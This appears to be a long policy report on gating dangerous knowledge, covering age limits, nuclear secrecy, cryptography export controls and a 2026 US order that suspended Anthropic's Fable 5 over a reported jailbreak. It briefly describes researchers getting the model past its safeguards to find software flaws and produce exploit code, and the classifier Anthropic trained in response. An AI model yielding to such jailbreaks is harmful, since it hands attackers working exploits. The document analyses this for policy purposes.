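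A parent may reasonably waive an age limit that protects their own child, for example by letting a mature 16-year-old read violent fiction. A parent should not be able to waive a limit that protects other people, because they cannot accept the risk of a break-in on behalf of the company that would suffer it. The limit's purpose also affects which errors matter. A child whom a companion chatbot mistakes for an adult loses the protection the rule was meant to provide, but it may harm no one if Daybreak mistakenly admits a careful 17-year-old.

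Predicting age from behaviour works better for protective limits than for limits on dangerous capabilities. A chatbot can apply cautious settings to anyone who seems young and let adults remove them. A developer limiting dangerous capabilities has to restrict everyone first and then ask for evidence, which can include more than a birth date. The minimum ages for studying mysticism in Brody had a similar weakness, because the rabbis used age as a proxy for learning, which they could have tested directly.

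A developer could instead treat young users like learner drivers. A teacher or employer would apply on their behalf and supervise the work, and the model would help only with attacks on a practice network. This would preserve most of the educational benefit, but the developer would need technical controls to enforce that limit, because a teenager could copy a working exploit and use it elsewhere.

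Few people under 18 have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so an age limit would exclude few honest users. It would also prevent little misuse if the developer already required users to have an approved laboratory project, because that requirement would exclude nearly all minors.

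## State control of technical knowledge

Age limits and identity checks restrict who may use a service. The US government has sometimes tried to restrict technical knowledge itself, even when private citizens had worked it out on their own. Some of its secrecy about nuclear weapons has lasted since the 1940s, but by 2000 it had relaxed most of its export controls on cryptography, the science of secure communication.

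### Physicists censor themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, the refugee physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results that could help Nazi Germany build a bomb. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, this first attempt failed, partly because Szilard could not reach an agreement with the leading French team. But by June 1940, a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers and arranged for journals to print them later under their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit.

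One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the graphite paper may therefore have mattered a great deal, but only because the Germans made a mistake that the Americans could not have counted on.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had a strict "need to know" rule, under which people received only the information their own job required. This limited what any one spy could learn, but it also delayed the work at least once.

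### Secret from the moment of creation

After World War II, Congress considered leaving basic nuclear science open and restricting only the technology. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in North America strengthened the case for strict control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore created a broad category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb), and using that material to generate power.

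Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret as soon as it exists, whoever thought of it. According to Quist, a private citizen may lawfully come up with such an idea but may not share it without authorisation.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the system, usually got cooperation by asking for it. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium.

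Total secrecy was impractical once the government wanted private companies to build power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data but let officials declassify data that posed no "undue risk". Previously, they had to find that publication would not harm national security at all. From 1955, companies could get permits to use restricted information on civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission also introduced an "L" clearance for less sensitive material alongside the full "Q" clearance.

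*Access to matter classified as National Security Information and Restricted Data*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for the companies it regulates, requires both a clearance (a Q or L authorisation) and an established need to know. According to the definitions in eCFR, people visiting another site to exchange classified information bring a letter from their organisation that verifies both. The clearance is a judgement about the person, while need to know limits that person to particular material. AI developers' access tiers resemble the clearance more closely, since an approved security tester can ask about many systems without showing a need for each answer.

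Neither condition stops a trusted insider from leaking secrets the job requires. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether a country could design a nuclear bomb without spying. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory asked young physicists to produce a credible design using only open literature, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records.

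David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not reveal whether an idea was right. The physicists still needed Q clearances, because anything useful they came up with would be Restricted Data.

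The laboratory had planned for one year, but the project took about three. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler uranium design used at Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper. The physicists later learned that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the bomb, so this result depends on the judgement of Livermore's experts.

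James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well. He ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

A design is also only a small part of what it takes to build a weapon. The project's report estimated that producing 50 kilograms of plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Builders would also need tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and working with experts. Frank thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The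 National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it thinks design information deserves protection.

Making the material takes knowledge too, so the two barriers overlap. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed years of work and many imported parts before it had a bomb. Secrecy about uranium enrichment may therefore have protected more than secrecy about weapon design.

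### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on the basic principles of the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He had worked out the principles through six months of reading, interviews and officially permitted visits to weapons plants, and said he had used only public sources. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

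The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found that it contained vital ideas missing from the public literature, and that selecting and connecting its other ideas had taken skill. He thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner.

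Warren's main argument was that a later court could undo a wrong decision against the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He first suggested mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. When the parties did not agree, he barred the magazine from publishing the technical material. He believed the order was the first of its kind in American history.

An irreversible danger deserves extra weight. But Warren's argument could justify suppressing almost any text that might contribute to a catastrophe, unless the court also asks how much suppression would reduce the risk. The magazine's essay *WRESTLING WITH LEVIATHAN* counted more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least one of the disputed ideas.

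Secrecy also made the case hard for the defendants to fight. Morland and the editors declined security clearances because they would have had to promise silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they learned. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

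Meanwhile, the information kept coming out. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that this did not make the contents public. Physicists at Argonne, another government laboratory, complained in a letter to a senator that officials' statements in the case had confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers published it.

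Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator describing a design of his own and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order to stop a student paper in California from printing the letter. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter, and the next day the government moved to drop its cases. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

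The Progressive's editors wrote in that issue that the attempt to suppress the article had released far more technical information than the article contained. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Argonne physicists had made a similar complaint months earlier. To persuade a judge that a text is dangerous, a government has to argue that the text is correct, which a foreign weapons programme would want to know. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether it can enforce "born classified" against someone who never had access to secrets.

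### Did the secret slow anyone down?

Two physicists debated this question privately during the case. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, had supported the government in a sworn statement, while Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, supported the magazine. Morland (2002) published their letters in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*.

Kidder argued that the central idea was no longer secret. A Soviet physicist had described it openly in 1976 in connection with fusion energy, and researchers in Japan and West Germany understood it. Any country capable of building an atomic bomb could assign a few competent physicists to search the literature, and he saw no chance that they would miss the idea. The real obstacles were getting fissile material and conducting a series of nuclear tests that the whole world would notice.

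Bethe doubted that foreign scientists would put the scattered pieces together. His best evidence was France, which had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb but took eight years (Bethe said ten) to get from its first atomic test in 1960 to its first thermonuclear test in 1968. He worried most about countries such as Argentina and South Africa, whose scientists might not find the idea unaided. Even if other barriers mattered more, he wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence.

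In his last note, Bethe conceded Kidder's points about two of the published sources but not about France. The French delay suggests that not knowing one idea can set a capable country back several years. As Kidder replied, though, other technical or political problems may have caused the delay, and France did not have the information disclosed in 1976.

### Encryption as a weapon

Cryptography doesn't depend on a scarce material like plutonium. Anyone who understands a method can write a program that uses it, and any computer can run that program. Secret methods can also be rediscovered independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ secretly developed public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, knowing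 nothing of the British work, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997.

Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but the government listed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting files and email. Others posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges.

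The export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook containing source code, but not a disk with the same code. In 1997, PGP's supporters used this difference to ship a new version to Europe as printed books. Volunteers there scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program.

Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, produced a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an export version whose keys had only 40 secret bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper might have to try:

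2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

A machine testing a million keys a second would get through all possible 40-bit keys in about 13 days. With 128-bit keys, it would take 2^88 times as long, far longer than the age of the universe. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days using borrowed computer time.

From 1996 Americans could download the strong-encryption version of Netscape's browser after giving their name and address and declaring that they were citizens or permanent residents. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a similar declaration for PGP. With these checks a company could show that it had tried to obey the law, but one dishonest or careless user could still send a copy abroad. Foreigners could also get strong encryption without a leaked copy by using Fortify, a free Australian program that restored full-strength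 encryption to Netscape's export browser.

The weak versions also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that attackers could make some modern browsers use them.

### Why the government gave way

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996 and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. The government allowed exports of stronger encryption in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials.

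Civil liberties groups often credit the courts with the relaxation of the encryption rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one, treating source code as protected speech. The full court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the rules changed before it could decide. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, won a similar ruling in April 2000, after the main relaxation. The court in his case added that the government has more power to regulate code than other speech, because code also makes computers do things.

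These cases probably help explain the new freedom to post source code, which both men wanted. They explain less about retail products, which companies mostly sold without publishing the code. Lobbying and foreign competition seem more important there. Software companies complained of lost sales, and more than half of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so American rules were no longer keeping encryption from foreigners who wanted it.

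The government had also found few buyers for its preferred alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip, proposed in 1993, would encrypt phone calls while officials kept copies of the keys. Intelligence agencies may have dropped their objections because they expected to get around encryption in other ways. Documents leaked in 2013 described large American efforts to do that, but they don't show what officials expected in 2000.

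The controls may still have given the agencies more time, since few people look for a stronger browser when the standard one works. But most web traffic remained unencrypted for years after 2000, so export law was only one reason encryption spread slowly.

### Exporting to the next desk

Other technology remained under export control, and a company can break these rules without sending anything abroad. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. It can happen through a conversation, an inspection of equipment or access to source code, and the employer may need a licence first. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign.

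For most goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An Iranian engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for military technology count every citizenship a person has ever held, so the same engineer also counts as Iranian. The stricter rule may catch people who are still loyal to a former country, but it also penalises those who left because they opposed its government. The US government restricted access by nationality again in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.

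The Commerce Department's rules exclude published information and ordinary course teaching, because universities could hardly operate if every foreign student needed a licence. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work that scientists normally publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's trade secrets, but the research can lose the exclusion if the sponsor has a right to block publication. Dutch officials interpreted a comparable European exemption narrowly when they demanded an export licence for a bird flu paper.

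John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, took on restricted work for the US Air Force, so the protection for open research did not apply to that work. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data on military drones, and in 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

These exclusions make the law easier to enforce because it then mainly covers knowledge that companies and military sponsors already want to protect. They also let an author put a dangerous finding beyond the law's control by publishing it first.

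### When control lasted

Governments controlled technical knowledge longest when few people held it, using it required something expensive, its boundaries were clear, and outsiders could not easily rediscover it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Mostly government laboratories and contractors | Universities, companies and hobbyists |
| What else a user needs | Fissile material, factories, specialists | An ordinary computer |
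| Boundary | Fairly clear for weapon parts, unclear for physics | Unclear, since the same code protects banks and criminals |
| Rediscovery | Slow for most countries | Frequent |

The number of capable outsiders matters more than it might seem. Suppose each of n independent groups has a probability p of rediscovering a secret in any given year. The chance that it survives for t years is:

(1 − p)^(nt)

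If each group has a 2% chance per year of discovering a secret, the chance that none of five groups discovers it within ten years is about 36%. With 50 groups, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real groups read one another's work and one success can encourage the rest.

When a technical secret gets out, the need for expensive facilities can still limit who uses it. Hydrogen bombs did not spread quickly after Morland's article appeared, because countries still needed reactors and test sites to develop them. North Korea, for example, did not test what was probably a hydrogen bomb until 2017. Treaties and alliances also discouraged countries from building such weapons, so secrecy was only part of the reason they spread slowly.

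By these standards, dangerous help with biology should be easier to control than help with hacking, since a biological attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while someone with a working exploit may need only an internet connection. Few companies have leading AI models for now because training one is so expensive. But these companies compete with one another and with developers of open-weight models, so a restriction by one company may work only until another developer releases a comparable model.

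## When governments order or regulate a gate

In June 2026 the US government applied export law, which had mostly dealt with goods, documents and code, to conversations with an AI model. Within hours, Anthropic shut off two models worldwide. Congress is now considering bills that would give officials clearer power to halt a model, but none is known to require developers to check who their users are.

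### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

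Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. His blog post about the announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), records that the last reply came just before 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

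Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable remained unavailable. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

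The June 26 letter in effect replaced a nationality rule with a list of organisations. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos again, but Americans still had no access if their employer was not on the list.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out four commitments to the government:

- early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
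- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security

None of these involves checking users' nationality. The government dropped the condition it had imposed on 12 June and got more oversight of the developer instead.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

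Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report of a jailbreak, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic attributes the report to researchers at Amazon, one of its investors and partners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, and the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

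According to Anthropic, the researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. But Anthropic ran them itself, and they cover only the flaws in the report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same jailbreak would unlock something worse. Anthropic answered that it worked only on the harmless requests inside its safety margin, and that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

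Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. So even if Anthropic was right about the risk, the settlement left its customers with more false blocks.

The government's motives are also disputed. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But the administration also had a report that is hard to dismiss as a pretext, because it came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

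### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to many people outside those services, covering a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

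Officials also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some exploit code. This would justify blocking particular answers more easily than banning all use.
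- **Access itself.** This is what the order covered, and it has the weakest legal support.

A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a person chatting with Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export control law to such use, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

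The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. This comparison to ordinary software is useful but imperfect, because distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program's code.

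Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best practical defence of the order. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it made sense to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't establish that export law allowed the action. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with the letter available, judged the basis novel and uncertain. Its case is stronger because it addresses the order's wording.

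### Finding the foreigner behind an API key

Even with more time, Anthropic would have struggled to enforce a nationality rule. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but the rule allowed an American in Paris to use Fable and barred a French tourist in New York. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. A foreign passport doesn't prove that the rule barred its holder, who may be a permanent resident of the United States, because export law doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign.

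The problem is harder when a business builds Claude into its own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the order could cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that sends data to a controlled model. Some of those systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might not know it was using Fable.

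Suppose an American bank has a program that uses Fable to review new code every night. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's API key but not the staff behind them. An American wrote the program, a colleague from India submitted the code, and a contractor in Poland reads the review. The two foreign nationals use Claude's work without ever logging in to it. To comply, the bank would have to link each request to everyone who contributes to it or might read the answer.

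Anthropic could have used easier but weaker methods. It could have asked users to declare that they were American, as Netscape did in the 1990s, and accepted that some would lie. It could also have relied on employers to certify their staff, since defence contractors already keep such records. Neither method could have been set up on a Friday evening, and Anthropic would have faced legal penalties if the government judged its method inadequate. Lutnick's annex avoided most of the problem by exempting everyone at a named organisation.

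### A request to OpenAI

The government also restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but without a legal order. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to ensure its safeguards were adequate. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

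OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a gradual release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The company objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from defenders and said it should not become permanent.

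President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling agencies to set up a voluntary system. Under it, companies could give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models, according to Fortune (2026). Agencies had not yet worked out the details when the GPT-5.6 request came. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. A voluntary arrangement also gives outsiders little to challenge, because there may be no published criteria and no order for a court to review.

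### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Governments could also require companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models to check their customers' identities, as Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They pointed to a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Under their scheme, providers would identify only customers who used computing power above a high threshold, keep records and report risky cases to the government. Officials could then act against one customer without cutting off a whole country.

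In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

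These checks would make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but they would do little to control who uses a finished one. A cloud provider can identify the company that rents its chips but normally has no contact with the people who use that company's chatbot.

### Bills that would let the government halt a model

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties increase with the developer's size.

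The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and warns the developer, who gets a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
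2. A provisional order can last 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.
3. Each order states its basis and what the developer must do to end it.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

The Amazon report would probably not have met this test, since it concerned a handful of software flaws. But one of Anthropic's main arguments, that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer, might also have failed. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model".

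The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether they could still use export law by citing a smaller risk, as they might have to in a case like Fable's.

Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework covering risk thresholds, outside assessment, model weight security and incident response. The framework would not have to cover identity checks on users. The Secretary's power to "restrict" deployment might include limiting a model to vetted customers, but the bill sets no standard for vetting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still be the first to decide whether to release a risky model.

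Senators have been working on a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would let the government block unsafe releases and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill. The bill uses similar thresholds for harm but gives the Commerce Department less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker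 than the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Role of the courts | Verification of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Review after the order | Not among the listed duties |
| Senate draft | The government, details unsettled | Hear a developer's challenge | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Approve before any halt | None reported |

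Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from a hasty or spiteful order, but it could delay the response by hours or days in a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are faster, and their time limits reduce the damage from a mistake.

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union lets developers choose whether to use gates. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists restricting API access to vetted users as one way to do this. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

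Since January 2023, China has required providers of services that generate text, images, sound or video to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. These checks help the authorities trace people who publish forbidden material, and would also help them find someone who had used a chatbot in an attack. But they don't separate security professionals from other users, because everyone goes through the same check.

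### Who can punish what

A user who lies to get into a trusted access programme mainly risks losing the account. Lying to a private company is not in itself a federal crime in the United States, though using a forged passport or someone else's identity usually is. A separate law punishes false statements to the federal government with up to five years in prison. It might cover an application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the company reviews with the government.

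An approved user who breaks the rules may be harder to prosecute than someone who uses a stolen account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the hacking conviction of a police sergeant who had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the main federal hacking law. By the same reasoning, an approved tester probably does not break that law just by asking Claude for a forbidden exploit, though using the exploit on someone else's network is still a crime.

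A customer who resells access breaks the contract, so the developer can cut them off and sue. For 18 days in June, reselling Fable to a foreigner might also have violated export law, if access counts as an export. Wilful violations of that law carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Since the export controls ended, enforcement has mostly been up to the developer again.

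AI developers that are careless about checking their customers face little direct punishment. Federal law requires banks to check theirs, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after its weak controls let criminals launder money. No comparable federal law applies to AI companies. Regulators could act against a company that lied about its checks, and a victim could sue for negligence, but the victim would have to prove that giving the wrong person access led to the harm.

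California's SB 53 is a partial remedy. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to vet users of a dangerous model, ignoring that promise could be illegal. The FRONTIER Act would work in much the same way, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would override closely related state laws. Both approaches give developers a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking their promises.

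### Free speech and due process

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech problems as the old controls on encryption. It says people need the best software to communicate and protect themselves, and that export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It also says the June order may have been punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

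The government could reply that courts in the encryption cases protected people who wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic was selling the use of a model and keeping its code private. It could add that the court in Peter Junger's case allowed more regulation of code than of other speech, and that the same reasoning could apply to a model. It could also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's national security reasons and upheld a law that threatened to close a platform with about 170 million American users. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and a letter that one official sends without published reasons deserves less deference, especially when it also deprives Americans of a service.

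The due-process objection is stronger. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence before the models went offline. It accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic's customers had even less say. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable and sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

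In an emergency, American courts let officials act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry from a cold store without one, because the owner could sue afterwards. That reasoning depends on a real chance to contest the decision later, and export law makes such challenges difficult. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore had to argue that the order exceeded the department's legal powers or violated the Constitution.

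Legion dropped its case in July, after Fable had returned. As in the *Progressive* case, the government lifted its restriction before a court could decide whether it was lawful, so officials could impose a similar one again. The FRONTIER Act would give developers the right to a prompt hearing, but its summary mentions no such right for customers like Legion.

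## How restricted capability leaks

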